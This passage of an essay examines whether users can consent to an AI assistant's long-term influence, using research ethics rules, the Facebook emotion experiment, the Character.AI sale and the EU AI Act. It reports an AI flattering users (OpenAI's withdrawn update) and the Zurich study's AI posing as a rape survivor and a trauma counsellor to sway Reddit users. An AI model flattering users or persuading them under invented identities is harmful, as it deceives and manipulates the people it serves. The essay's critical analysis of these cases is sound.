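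Philosophers and doctors disagree about how much influence makes a choice involuntary. *Voluntariness of Consent to Research* (Appelbaum, Lidz and Klitzman, 2009) proposes a narrow test, under which a decision is involuntary only if it was caused by an external influence that was both intentional and illegitimate. Influence would probably meet this test if a company deliberately made its assistant act hurt when users tried to leave. Flattery that training produced by accident wouldn't meet it, because the company didn't intend it. That seems too generous once the company has learned what its product does and left it unchanged to keep subscribers.

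Research on heroin raises the question of whether dependence itself prevents consent. In *Cynthia's Dilemma*, Charland (2002) doubts that people addicted to heroin are competent to consent to trials in which doctors prescribe it to them. In *Addiction and Autonomy*, Foddy and Savulescu (2006) reply that a strong desire doesn't stop a person from making an autonomous choice, and that people with an addiction can think clearly when they approach researchers.

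The reply is more convincing when applied to a chatbot, which doesn't intoxicate anyone. It would be insulting to tell Joan that she can't consent because she likes her assistant too much. Still, the more she depends on it, the less the company can learn from her wish to continue about whether the arrangement is good for her.

Joan might learn more from a break. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott and colleagues paid a random group of people to deactivate Facebook for four weeks. They spent more time with family and friends, reported somewhat higher well-being, and used Facebook less after the experiment ended. Apparently, some of them wanted to use it less once they had tried going without it. Chatbots may be different, but Joan could try a month without the assistant and then decide whether to go back. If she went back after a month of calling her sister, her choice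 would be better informed than if she had let the service renew by default again.

### People with fewer choices

A choice can be voluntary even when there is no good alternative. A patient, for example, can consent to the only operation that might save her. Someone who talks to a chatbot because he has nobody else may likewise be choosing sensibly. Tappin describes an experiment in which 15 minutes with GPT-3 reduced loneliness about as much as 15 minutes with an anonymous stranger, while watching YouTube or sitting alone with one's thoughts didn't reduce it. Taking the chatbot away from a lonely person to protect his free choice could leave him worse off.

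A lonely user is easier to exploit because he will put up with worse treatment before he leaves. It would be more troubling if the assistant had helped cause the loneliness. For example, a user named Joan could have called her sister in January, but by December the call would be awkward and cancelling the assistant would be harder for her than at the start. If the assistant contributed to the distance between them, the company can't cite her lack of alternatives as evidence that she needs it.

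Children usually can't give this kind of consent. In medicine, a parent gives permission and doctors also ask an older child to agree. This works less well for a chatbot, because a parent may never see the conversations and a teenager may tell it exactly what she wouldn't tell her parents. Her values are also changing quickly even without a chatbot, so the ones she had at sign-up are a poor standard for judging the later ones. In 2025, Character.AI responded to concerns about teenagers' safety by no longer letting users under 18 have open-ended conversations with its chatbots, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*.

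If Joan's employer or university required her to use the assistant, her agreement would mean little. In their guidance, European data protection regulators doubt that employees can consent freely, because they may fear what will happen if they refuse. An employer may have good reasons to require an AI tool, but it can't justify the tool's influence by saying that its staff consented. It should confine the assistant to work tasks, keep personal conversations out of its memory and offer another way to do the job where it can.

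Social pressure is a milder constraint on free choice. Kane describes people taking up AI because they fear being left behind. The same is true of most new technologies, and it wouldn't normally invalidate consent. The pressure becomes more serious if people can no longer book a doctor's appointment or apply for a job without an assistant that also remembers their private conversations.

### When to ask again

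Renewed consent means asking for consent again when the system, the evidence or the person has changed. Whether the change could have affected the original decision matters more than how much time has passed.

| Change | Example | What Joan would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| New model | An update makes the assistant more agreeable | How much more often it takes the user's side |
| New evidence | A trial finds that personal conversations reduce people's wish for human listeners | The size of the effect and how long the trial lasted |
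| New owner | Another company buys the service | Who will hold her conversations, and what the buyer may change |
| Marked change in use | She goes from work questions to nightly talks about her family | How her use has changed since she agreed |

Most updates to a model wouldn't need Joan's permission, but a few would. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update because it made the system too flattering. An update like that can change what a user has agreed to even if the terms and the price stay the same. As with Joan's own values, the company should compare each new version with the one she accepted in January, not only with the previous one.

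A change in use may be the most revealing trigger, because Joan might never have noticed that a tool for career questions had become her main confidant. But detecting the change requires the company to monitor her more closely. The company could reduce the intrusion by counting topics without letting staff read the conversations and showing the counts only to her.

### The sale of Character.AI

Character.AI, the service whose users Zhang and colleagues followed, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. It had about 12 million monthly users, who typically spent two hours a day on it, according to a Justice Department filing described in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026). When users asked the chatbot whether it would share their conversations, it replied, "Not without your explicit permission." But the privacy policy let the company transfer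 personal information in a sale, and the company had updated that policy in July while looking for a buyer.

The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the sale, arguing that Character.AI had promised never to sell users' data (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say*).

Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, describes the contract that the buyer, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, signed in November. The contract required a court order allowing the chats to move "without requiring any further consent of any third parties". Character.AI's privacy promises would expire when the sale closed, and the buyer committed to no privacy or safety rules after that.

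The same buyer then won the auction with a higher bid of over $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company says that users' information will move with the platform so they can keep their characters and chat histories, but that the accounts and data of under-18s won't. It denies that this is a sale to a data buyer. The court has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December and ordered an independent privacy ombudsman to review any sale of user data, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026).

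Most of the objections concern privacy, but the sale also transfers the means of influencing people. The buyer will get the characters users are attached to, the models behind them and a record of what each user has confided. The buyer could then make a character more demanding or have it recommend products. A user who disliked this would lose the character if she left, so staying would be weak evidence that she had accepted the new owner.

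The best argument against asking everyone first is that interrupting the service could hurt people who rely on it. Creditors would probably also get less for a platform whose users had to opt in. Sydney Saubestre, a privacy analyst whom Smalley quotes, thinks customers should at least have to opt in before their data goes to the buyer.

A compromise could protect users without cutting anyone off. The service would run as before for, say, three months, during which the new owner could not change the characters or use old chats for anything but running the service. Users who accepted the new terms would carry on under them, while those who refused could download their conversations before the company deleted them. Silence should count as refusal, because many people with old accounts will never see the notice.

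### Dynamic consent and the cost of asking

Some medical researchers routinely ask participants for consent again. *Dynamic consent* (Kaye and colleagues, 2015) describes an online system that lets a participant see how researchers use her samples and data, agree to or refuse new studies, choose how often researchers contact her, and change her mind later. Her choices stay attached to her samples and data, so recipients know what she permits. The CHRIS health study in northern Italy has worked this way for over ten years.

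Joan's assistant could have a similar page. It would list what the assistant remembers, which subjects she has put off limits, what the latest trials found, and every choice she has made since January. What biobank researchers do with a donor's blood doesn't change her opinion of their research, but Joan would make each new choice after more exposure to the assistant. So it would make sense for her restrictions to take effect at once and for any loosening of them to wait a few days.

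In *Broad consent versus dynamic consent in biobank research*, Steinsbekk, Myskja and Solberg (2013) prefer broad consent, combined with ethical review and regular information, to dynamic consent. They don't think passive participation is an ethical problem. Many people, perhaps including Joan, would rather trust a competent committee than manage their own permissions.

Asking too often also makes the answers less meaningful. European websites ask about cookies so often that many people click whatever makes the box disappear. If ten services each asked Joan one question a month, she would get 120 a year and would probably give the one about her family no more thought than the rest.

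Repeated requests can also wear down someone who has refused. Suppose Joan doesn't want the assistant to remember anything about her family, but each time the company asks, there is a 10 percent chance that she agrees just to get rid of the question. If it asks every month, the chance that she agrees within a year is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72 percent, even if her wishes never change. The company should ask again about what she has accepted, but leave her refusals alone until she brings them up herself.

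## What research ethics requires of behavioural studies

If a university had wanted to give Joan the same assistant for a year and study how it changed her, an ethics board would normally have had to approve the plan before anyone asked for her consent. The company could put the assistant on sale without such approval. Research rules have covered unknown effects, concealment and withdrawal for decades, so they are a useful standard for judging the company, even though most of them don't apply to products.

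### The principles behind the rules

In 1974, the US Congress set up a commission to work out the ethics of research on human beings. The commission published the Belmont Report in 1979, and HHS's *Read the Belmont Report* contains the full text.

The commission chose three principles. Respect for persons means letting people make their own decisions and protecting those who are less able to. Beneficence means avoiding harm, and making a study's benefits as large and its risks as small as possible. Justice means sharing the burdens and benefits of research fairly. Researchers in the Tuskegee study violated this principle when they withheld treatment from disadvantaged Black men with syphilis to observe how the disease progressed. In practice, the principles require informed consent, an assessment of risks and benefits, and fair selection of participants.

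The commission thought that volunteers might want to know more than patients do, because a patient accepts risks to get treatment she needs, while a volunteer may accept them only for the sake of knowledge. It therefore suggested asking what a "reasonable volunteer" would want to know. Joan falls somewhere between a patient and a volunteer. She wanted advice for herself, but if the company gave her an experimental version to see whether it kept people subscribed, she would be taking a risk for someone else's benefit without having volunteered.

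Researchers are also responsible for checking that participants have understood, especially when the risks are serious. The commission counted psychological and social harms as risks, as well as physical ones, so growing apart from a sister could be a research risk.

### What researchers must tell people

The main American regulation is the Common Rule, which covers research that federal agencies conduct, fund or regulate. Under eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects* (2017), a consent form must open with a short summary of the main reasons for and against taking part. It must then cover the study's purpose, length and procedures, its foreseeable risks and likely benefits, any alternatives that might suit the participant better, how far her records will stay confidential, and whom to contact with questions. If the risks are more than minimal, the form must say whether injured participants get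 treatment or compensation. It must also say that she can refuse, or leave at any time, without penalty.

A consent form can't include terms under which participants give up legal rights or release the researchers from liability for negligence. Software companies often use their terms of service to limit their liability as far as the law allows, so the terms Joan accepted when she ticked the box might have failed as a research consent form even if she had read them in full.

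Two more provisions deal with unpredictable effects. Where appropriate, researchers must tell participants that a procedure may involve risks that are "currently unforeseeable", and that the researchers will share significant new findings that might affect participants' willingness to continue. FDA's *Informed Consent Information Sheet* similarly treats consent as a process that often continues after the participant signs.

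American regulators have therefore rejected the strict view that nobody can consent to a study with unknown effects. But they don't let researchers rely on the warning alone. A board has normally judged the risks reasonable before a volunteer reads the warning, and she can expect to hear about important findings. Suppose a trial found that nightly conversations about family made people less close to their relatives. A researcher who had promised Joan such updates would have to tell her, but a company that had promised nothing could carry on without doing so.

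### When researchers may withhold information

Some studies would fail if participants knew what they were about. The Common Rule lets a board waive consent, or leave out parts of it, on these conditions:

- the study involves no more than minimal risk
- researchers couldn't practicably do it without the waiver
- if they use information that identifies people, they couldn't practicably use anonymous information instead
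- the waiver won't harm participants' rights or welfare
- participants get relevant information afterwards, whenever appropriate

A risk is minimal if the expected harm or discomfort is no more likely or severe than what people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine examinations. This definition is awkward to apply to chatbots because many people now use one every day. If daily life already includes a flattering assistant, a study of flattering assistants adds little risk under this definition, even if those assistants do a lot of harm.

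The Common Rule also exempts some "benign behavioral interventions", such as puzzles and online games, if adults agree to them in advance. The intervention has to be brief, harmless and unlikely to have a significant lasting adverse effect, so a year of personal advice wouldn't qualify. If the study involves deception, participants must first agree that researchers may mislead them or keep them unaware of its purpose. A person can knowingly give that permission without learning what the deception is, just as Joan could permit some methods of influence without knowing their results.

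The Belmont Report allows researchers to withhold information from participants only if this is truly necessary for the study, hides no risk that is more than minimal, and is accompanied by an adequate plan to debrief participants where appropriate. Under the report, researchers should also distinguish cases where disclosure would ruin the study from cases where it would merely inconvenience them.

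The American Psychological Association's ethics code has more detailed rules on deception. Psychologists may deceive participants only if the study's likely value justifies it and no effective honest method is feasible. They may not deceive people about research reasonably expected to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. They must explain the deception as early as they can, preferably when participation ends and at the latest when data collection ends, and let participants withdraw their data. They must also offer a prompt debriefing, correct any misconceptions they know about and take reasonable steps to limit any harm they discover. The association was still discussing a draft revision of the code in August 2026, according to its *Ethics Committee Presents*.

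The debriefing rules suit short laboratory studies better than year-long studies in people's homes. In a year-long study, a psychologist could debrief participants by the final deadline and still have misled them for the whole year. Experiments on debriefing also suggest that an explanation at the end might not undo the influence.

### What an ethics board can do that a form can't

The Common Rule requires an ethics board, or institutional review board, to have at least five members, including at least one from outside science and at least one with no other connection to the institution. Members can't review projects in which they have a conflicting interest.

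A consent form lets a person accept or refuse a risk, but it doesn't reduce the risk. If researchers proposed giving people a flattering AI assistant for a year, an ethics board could require them to shorten the trial, exclude people in crisis or check each month whether participants were losing touch with friends. It could also reject the project, even if many people were eager to sign up, if the risks were unreasonable given how little anyone would learn.

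Participants also can't see each other's results. Suppose three people in a trial stopped speaking to their families in the same month. Each would probably blame a quarrel, but someone looking at all three might suspect the assistant. A board can require researchers to monitor the data for such patterns, and can suspend a study after unexpected serious harm. It normally reviews riskier studies at least once a year.

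But boards depend heavily on what researchers tell them, and they look mainly at the study itself. Under the Common Rule, they should not count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings among its risks. A board could therefore approve an experiment from which companies would learn how to make chatbots harder to leave, as long as the researchers treated the participants well.

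### Facebook's experiment on emotions

For one week in January 2012, Facebook ran an experiment on 689,003 people to test whether emotions spread through its News Feed, the page where users see their friends' posts. It showed some people fewer posts with positive words and others fewer posts with negative words. Each such post had a 10 to 90 percent chance of being left out whenever the person loaded the feed, though it stayed visible on the friend's own page. Control groups lost a similar share of posts at random.

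Adam Kramer of Facebook published the results in 2014 with Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, who had worked on the study at Cornell University. When people saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. When they saw fewer negative posts, the share of positive words rose by 0.06 points and the share of negative words fell by 0.07 points. Participants wrote about 180 words each that week, so the largest effect amounts to roughly one fewer positive word per person every five or six weeks.

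Detecting a change that small required a huge sample. Word counts are a crude measure of mood, and the effect on a few people, such as those who were already depressed, could have been larger than the tiny average.

The paper justified the lack of a consent form by noting that software had counted the words, so no researcher had read anyone's posts. This was consistent with the data policy that every user accepts, "constituting informed consent for this research". But that addresses only privacy. Facebook had also changed what people saw to learn whether it would change how they felt, and a data policy doesn't cover that, just as Joan's ticked box didn't cover advice about her sister. According to Forbes, the policy didn't mention research until four months after the experiment. The Cornell Daily Sun (2014) reported Facebook's position that accepting the terms of use meant agreeing to any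 experiment by the company.

Cornell's ethics board decided that the project fell outside its programme because Facebook had run it for internal purposes. A Cornell spokesperson told the student newspaper that Hancock and Guillory had only taken part in early discussions and analysed the results, but the paper lists all three authors as designers of the research. According to an Atlantic article quoted by Retraction Watch, the journal editor who handled the paper said the authors had described Cornell's approval as covering a "pre-existing dataset". If academics can help plan an experiment, let a company run it and then treat the results as existing data, they can avoid the review they would have needed to run it themselves.

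Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion* identifies the two main objections to Facebook's study as the absence of real consent and of meaningful outside review. The journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, largely conceded the first in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*. He wrote that Facebook, as a private company, had no duty to follow the Common Rule, but that its practices may not have been fully consistent with the principles of informed consent and letting people opt out. The journal did not retract the paper. In October 2014, Facebook announced changes to its research practices, including an internal panel to review sensitive projects. The bioethicist Michelle Meyer (2014) was delighted that the company would keep publishing some of its research in peer-reviewed journals.

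An ethics board might well have approved a version of Facebook's news feed experiment. News feeds vary from week to week anyway, so the average risk was probably minimal. But a board would probably have asked Facebook to tell participants about the experiment afterwards, which would have taken one message per user. Facebook could also have invited people to join studies whose purpose they would learn later.

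Other methods could have answered part of the question without changing anyone's feed. In *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks* (2014), Coviello, Sohn and colleagues, including Kramer, used rain as a natural experiment. Rain changed the emotional content of people's posts, and the posts of their friends in dry cities changed too. In *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media* (2015), Ferrara and Yang observed a random sample of Twitter users for a week instead of manipulating what they saw, and cited ethical concerns about experiments like Facebook's. Neither method isolates the effect of a feed as cleanly as hiding posts at random does, so psychologists could reasonably disagree about whether an effective alternative existed.

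### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested whether AI could change people's minds on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The researchers posted 1,783 AI-written comments from accounts that posed as ordinary people. In some comments, the AI pretended to be a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor, or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

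The researchers tried three approaches. Some comments were based only on the user's post. Others imitated comments that had earned deltas before. For a third set, another AI model guessed the user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from her posting history, and the first model adapted its argument to her. In an unpublished draft, the researchers reported that about 17, 9 and 18 percent of these comments, respectively, earned deltas, compared with about 3 percent of human comments.

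Personalisation made almost no difference, which fits Akbulut and colleagues' finding that a chatbot's knowledge of its users had little effect on most measures. The gap between AI and human comments is harder to interpret, because a typical forum comment takes much less effort than a careful argument. The AI may have outperformed people who weren't trying very hard.

The users had not consented, and the forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments. The researchers argued that asking for consent would have made a realistic test impossible. In their instructions to the model, they falsely stated that users had given informed consent.

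Unlike Facebook, the researchers had gone to an ethics committee first. According to the university, the committee told them in 2024 that the project was exceptionally challenging. It advised them to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. The forum's moderators wrote that the researchers later switched from arguments based on general values to personalised ones without consulting the committee again. The Common Rule, which doesn't apply in Switzerland, would have required them to get approval before making such a change.

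These users posted their opinions in order to hear arguments against them, but that doesn't amount to accepting false evidence, such as an invented history as a rape survivor. The best defence of the experiment is that they had, in a sense, invited these arguments, and an argument can be good whoever wrote it. But someone who changed her mind about sexual violence because of the invented history had relied on an event that never happened. The deception also creates an obvious risk of distress when she finds out.

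The researchers could have done at least part of the study honestly. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had used old posts from the same forum to test its models' persuasiveness without experimenting on the forum's users. The researchers could also have recruited people willing to debate with a mixture of humans and AI systems. Both methods would be less realistic, but the study would have to be very valuable to justify using fake trauma to make it more realistic.

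The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after they had finished posting. The moderators told users in April and complained to the university, which gave the lead researcher a formal warning. The university at first declined to block publication because it considered the risks minimal and the findings important. After a public outcry and a threat of legal action from Reddit, the researchers decided not to publish, and the university said its committee would review such studies more strictly. Most of the people involved were debriefed only through the moderators' post, so users who missed it may still not know that an AI changed their minds.

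### Why companies face fewer rules than universities

A professor with a federal grant would need to take a plan to study whether a warmer assistant made 300 people more attached to it to her university's ethics board, but a company could make the same assistant warmer for 10 million people without that review.

The Common Rule applies only where a federal agency is involved, and it defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge". An update meant to improve one product generally doesn't meet that definition, even if the company learns a lot from it. KevinMD (2014) concludes that there would have been no controversy if Facebook had manipulated emotions for internal purposes only. This gives companies a reason to keep what they learn about their users secret, even though users would be better off if they published it.

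The Belmont commission had a moral reason for treating research differently from medical practice. Medical practice aims solely to help a particular patient and has a reasonable expectation of success. A researcher also wants knowledge, and that aim can conflict with the participant's interests, so someone else should check what the researcher is doing.

A product update doesn't fit that idea of practice well. The company also wants revenue, and it may have no evidence that the update helps anyone. If researchers are checked because they have a conflict of interest, the same reason applies to the company. The commission also wanted radically new procedures to be formally researched early, to find out whether they were safe and effective. Putting a new kind of adviser into millions of homes without a trial is hard to reconcile with that reasoning, although the commission was thinking of medicine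 and explicitly left the policy on social experiments to others.

Convenience is a better argument for the company's freedom. Google once ran 41 experiments to choose a shade of blue, and requiring an ethics board to approve each one would have achieved nothing. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication Research and Practice* observes that platforms don't ask users to consent to their tests and rarely tell them, but that the risk is usually minimal. This is a good reason to exempt trivial changes, but not changes to how an assistant responds when someone asks whether to leave her husband.

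University researchers can sometimes use the companies' tools without asking for consent either. In *Behavioral nudges in social media ads show limited ability to encourage COVID-19 vaccination across countries*, researchers used Meta's testing system to compare vaccination adverts in six countries. The University of Texas's ethics board declared the study exempt, and nobody sought informed consent, because Meta ran all the interactions and the researchers saw only totals. This was probably harmless for adverts. However, the same reasoning would let researchers test emotional manipulation through a company's tools as long as they never saw anyone's name, because it again treats privacy as the only concern.

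### The case for product experiments

In an A/B test, a company gives some users version A and others version B, then compares the results. People who dislike being test subjects often overlook that the company would otherwise pick a version on a hunch and give it to everyone.

Suppose a company's update would seriously harm one user in 1,000. Releasing it to 10 million people at once would harm about 10,000 of them. Trying it on 100,000 people first would harm about 100, and the company could spare the other 9,900 if it noticed the problem. In Nautilus' *Our Aversion to A/B Testing on Humans Is Dangerous*, Meyer objects to giving people who "happen to become CEO of a company" the power to decide by intuition, since they don't learn what works by getting that job.

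*Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports evidence from 16 studies with 5,873 participants. People often approved of giving everyone policy A or giving everyone policy B, but disapproved of a randomised experiment to find out which was better. In one scenario, a hospital wanted doctors to follow a safety checklist and could print it on their badges or hang it on the wall as a poster. Most people approved of either option, but fewer approved when the hospital director proposed trying both and comparing the number of infections.

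Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, reply that the original analysis was wrong, and that correcting it removes the effect in all seven scenarios they tested, out of nine. An invented example shows how such an effect could arise. Suppose 20 percent of people object to policy A, a different 20 percent object to policy B, and nobody minds experiments. If separate groups rate A, B and an experiment comparing them, 40 percent will object to the experiment, because it includes a policy they dislike. The experiment will look less popular than either policy even though no individual is inconsistent.

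*Critical Condition*, also by these three researchers, found in six studies of corporate experiments that people judged an experiment no more harshly than the worst policy in it. If they accepted every policy, they accepted the experiment, even when it involved deception, unequal outcomes and no consent.

Meyer's group responded by asking the same people about both the policies and the experiment. Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments they compare*, report that people often still disapproved of the experiment, which the example above can't explain. Mažar (2023), in *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize*, reported not finding the effect, but Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) suggested that those participants may have stopped paying attention because the descriptions were so long. Some people probably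 object to experiments as such, but nobody has settled how many, or in what circumstances.

Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb* quotes the original paper's warning that officials who expect objections may give up on experiments or run them in secret. Other companies would learn much the same lesson from Facebook's experience.

Even if many people are inconsistent, it doesn't follow that A/B tests need no consent. Someone who accepts an untested release but rejects a test could become consistent by accepting both or by objecting to both. For a chatbot that gives advice about marriages, objecting to both seems at least as reasonable.

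The defence also depends on the test measuring whatever might go wrong. After OpenAI withdrew its overly flattering ChatGPT update in April 2025, it explained that A/B tests had suggested users liked the new version. Some expert testers had felt that something was off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead. A comparison based on what users like can readily select for flattery. Such tests can also be too short. *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* notes that many medical trials need much longer follow-up than technology companies' tests allow. A two-week test could have shown whether Joan came back more often, but probably not whether she would stop calling her sister by autumn.

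### The EU's rules on real-world testing

The European Union's AI Act applies something like research consent to some commercial tests. Under Article 60, a company may test certain high-risk AI systems on people in real conditions before putting them on the market. It must send a plan to the national market surveillance authority and get approval, although in many cases no reply within 30 days counts as approval. It must also register the test and ensure that qualified people oversee it and can reverse or disregard the system's decisions. The test can last six months and be extended once, by up to six more.

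Except in some policing cases, participants must first give informed consent under Article 61. The company has to tell them clearly about:

- the nature and aims of the test, and any possible inconvenience
- the conditions of the test, including how long it will last
- their right to refuse, or to leave at any time without giving a reason
- how to ask for the reversal of a decision that the system makes about them
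- the test's identification number and whom to contact

The company must also date and document the consent and give the participant a copy. If she leaves, she can demand that the company delete her personal data.

This is much more than terms of service usually offer, but it suits decisions better than long-term influence. A company can reverse its rejection of a job application, but nobody can undo a year of small changes in how Joan sees her family. The list also refers to inconvenience rather than risks, which the Common Rule requires researchers to describe, and it has no equivalent of the American provisions on unforeseeable risks and new findings.

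The two articles probably wouldn't have helped Joan. They cover systems on the Act's high-risk list, such as those for hiring, education, credit and policing, and a general assistant that gives personal advice isn't on it. They also concern tests before a system goes on the market, so once the company has started selling an assistant, Article 60 doesn't require it to ask users before experimenting on them.

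The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amendment had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Articles 60 and 61 are in a separate chapter on supporting innovation, with a starting date of 2 August 2026, so they appear to apply already. They may have little practical effect for now, because companies have less reason to run a formal test when the duties it would prepare them for are more than a year away.

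### Joan's year as a study and as a product

The table compares a year-long, federally funded study at an American university with an ordinary consumer subscription. The assistant and the conversations are the same in both. The last column describes common practice, and a careful company could do better.

| Requirement | As a study | As a product |
|---|---|---|
| Review beforehand | A board weighs the risks and can change or reject the plan | The company decides for itself |
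| Purpose and procedures | The form explains that researchers want to see how a year of advice changes people | Joan learns that the assistant offers personalised help |
| Foreseeable risks | The form describes attachment and lower satisfaction with human company, with the evidence for each | A notice under the chat window mentions possible mistakes |
| Unforeseeable risks | The form states that her values may change in ways nobody can predict | The terms need not mention this |
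| Alternatives | The form suggests others that might suit her, such as a counsellor | The company has little reason to suggest any |
| Understanding | Researchers check that she has understood | She ticks a box |
| Legal rights | The form can't release anyone from liability for negligence | The terms may limit liability as far as the law allows |
| Vulnerable people | The board requires extra safeguards for them | A person in crisis can usually sign up like anyone else |
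| Concealment | Researchers must justify it to the board | The company may test different versions on her without telling her |
| New findings | Researchers tell her about findings that might make her leave | The company chooses whether to tell her |
| Monitoring | Researchers watch for harm, and the board can suspend the study | The company chooses what to measure and when to act |
| Withdrawal | She can leave without penalty, and the form explains what happens next | She can cancel, but may lose her history and the assistant she is used to |
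| Debriefing | In December, researchers explain anything they concealed and correct misunderstandings | The subscription renews |
| AI Act, Articles 60 and 61 | They don't apply to an American study | In Europe, they probably wouldn't cover an assistant for personal advice |

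## Protections that do not rest on the user's consent

Joan ticked her box without reading the terms, and she had almost none of the protection that research rules give even a volunteer who signs the form unread. Several scholars who have looked at agreements like hers concluded that individual consent should not be the main safeguard, because a safeguard should also protect people who don't read the terms.

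### The case against relying on consent

In *Some limits of informed consent*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill describes four cases where consent fails even in medicine. Some patients aren't competent to give it. Others, such as prisoners, can't easily refuse. Public health policies have to be the same for everybody, so people can't each choose how pure their tap water is. And a patient who describes her family's illnesses reveals facts about relatives who never agreed to share them.

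O'Neill's deeper objection applies to competent adults too. People consent to a description of what will happen, and their consent doesn't automatically extend to the consequences, even well-known ones. At Alder Hey, a British hospital, some parents who had agreed to let doctors remove tissue from their dead children objected when they learned that the doctors had removed organs. Organs consist of tissue, but O'Neill thinks the parents were right that they hadn't agreed to this. In *Informed Consent and Genetic Information*, O'Neill (2001) infers that "rather little can be legitimated by appeal to consent," since people grasp so little of what follows from their agreements.

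She would keep consent, but for the more modest purpose of assuring people that nobody has deceived or coerced them. A properly explained consent box could have given Joan that assurance in January, but it couldn't have shown that she accepted whatever effects the year had on her.

In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, the legal scholars Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) criticize the information side of consent. They found several hundred laws in three American states that require businesses to disclose information to customers. They argue that this method is bound to fail because it depends on too many people doing their part. Lawmakers must pick the right facts, businesses must present them usefully, and customers must read, understand and apply them.

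*The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (The Regulatory Review, 2015) argues that improving one notice doesn't help much when people get so many. An American agency designed a mortgage form that did well in experiments, but borrowers receive at least 50 forms when they close a loan. Even a perfect notice about AI influence would be one of many notices that people receive.

The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* argues that critics of mandated disclosure overreach, because disclosure often does seem to work. The critics' argument is also weaker against disclosure to experts. They think reviewers and other intermediaries can advise the public without a legal mandate. That is plausible for kettles, which a reviewer can buy and test. But only the AI company holds the records of what happened to its users over a year, so researchers would need a law to make it share them.

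Solove (2024), in *Murky Consent*, calls most consent to the use of personal data a fiction, and warns that making it more explicit can backfire by making companies feel more entitled. If Joan had passed a quiz about long-term influence in January, the company would have defended its conduct that year more confidently, though she still wouldn't have known what would happen. Solove wants the law to treat such consent as a weak licence that regulators can cancel. Companies that rely on it would have duties to obtain it properly, respect people's reasonable expectations, be loyal to them and avoid unreasonable risks.

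In *Defending Consent in Privacy Law*, Frischmann and Rajtmajer (2026) argue that critics give up on consent too early. They would require companies to produce reliable evidence that each person understood the important terms, and they note that businesses already test their own staff this way in online ethics training. This could work for anything the company can state, but for an unknown effect it could only establish that the user knew it was unknown.

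Richards and Hartzog argue in *The Pathologies of Digital Consent* that online consent deserves respect when people face the choice rarely, the possible harms are vivid and easy to imagine, and people have a reason to take the choice seriously. Joan's choice meets the first condition because she signed up only once. It clearly fails the second because a slow change in one's sense of duty is far from vivid.

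### Who decides if the user doesn't

Solove resists dropping consent altogether. Some people gladly trade their data for discounts, and a law that overrode every badly informed choice would leave people few choices.

The worry is greater when the subject is people's values. Suppose a legislature required AI assistants to encourage users to stay close to their families. Joan might have benefited, but a woman trying to escape violent parents would not. The state would also gain influence over what its citizens care about, and the next government might use it to have assistants encourage loyalty to the nation.

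In *Disconsents*, Levinson and Pozen (2026) distinguish two reasons for valuing consent. They suggest that in data privacy, consent is mainly a means of protecting people, and mandatory rules might protect them better. In sex, they suggest, consent is part of what makes the activity acceptable, so regulation couldn't replace it. Both reasons seem to apply to influence on a person's values. A regulator could protect Joan from exploitation without her consent, but it couldn't decide for her which changes in herself to welcome.

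Leaving companies unregulated wouldn't let Joan make that decision either, because people at the company already choose settings such as the chatbot's memory, persona and manner. *Playing with the dials of belief* (Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues, 2026) proposes that these settings can raise or lower how much weight people give to what a chatbot tells them. The theory is based partly on clinical reports, and the size of the effect is uncertain.

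A rule against flattering users to keep them subscribed would restrict the company without telling Joan what to value. Rules about how a company influences users therefore avoid much of the paternalism objection, but not all of it, because officials would still have to decide when kindness becomes flattery.

### Duties of loyalty

Doctors and lawyers know more than their clients and could profit from misleading them, so the law requires them to act in their clients' interests, keep clients' secrets and handle conflicts of interest properly. Levinson and Pozen mention proposals to put similar duties on technology companies, and Richards and Hartzog also want the law to rely more on trust and less on consent.

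Under a general duty of loyalty, the company couldn't use what Joan had confided about her sister to keep her talking, even if its terms of service allowed this. The duty would also cover tricks that nobody has invented yet, unlike a list of forbidden practices. A court or regulator would decide whether a company had been loyal, usually after something had gone wrong.

Medicine is a better model than legal practice for the duties the law might place on an AI assistant. A lawyer takes the client's side, and an assistant that did the same in a family quarrel would be a sycophant, whereas a good doctor tells patients things they don't want to hear. But doctors and patients mostly agree on what health is, and there is no comparable standard for how close a user should be to her sister. Even a perfectly loyal adviser could also change her values a great deal without meaning to.

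Pozen has been sceptical of these proposals. In 2019, he and Lina Khan objected that a company's directors already owe duties to its shareholders, whose interests may conflict with those of its users. A simpler problem is that users would waive an AI company's duty by accepting its terms of service, unless the law made the duty impossible to waive. Clients can waive many of a lawyer's conflicts of interest by giving informed consent.

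### Release in stages, with a reason to stop

An independent reviewer could examine an assistant before its release, much as an ethics board examines a study, and then let the company offer it first to a few thousand volunteers. The reviewer would decide when to widen access, so harms that appear quickly would affect fewer people.

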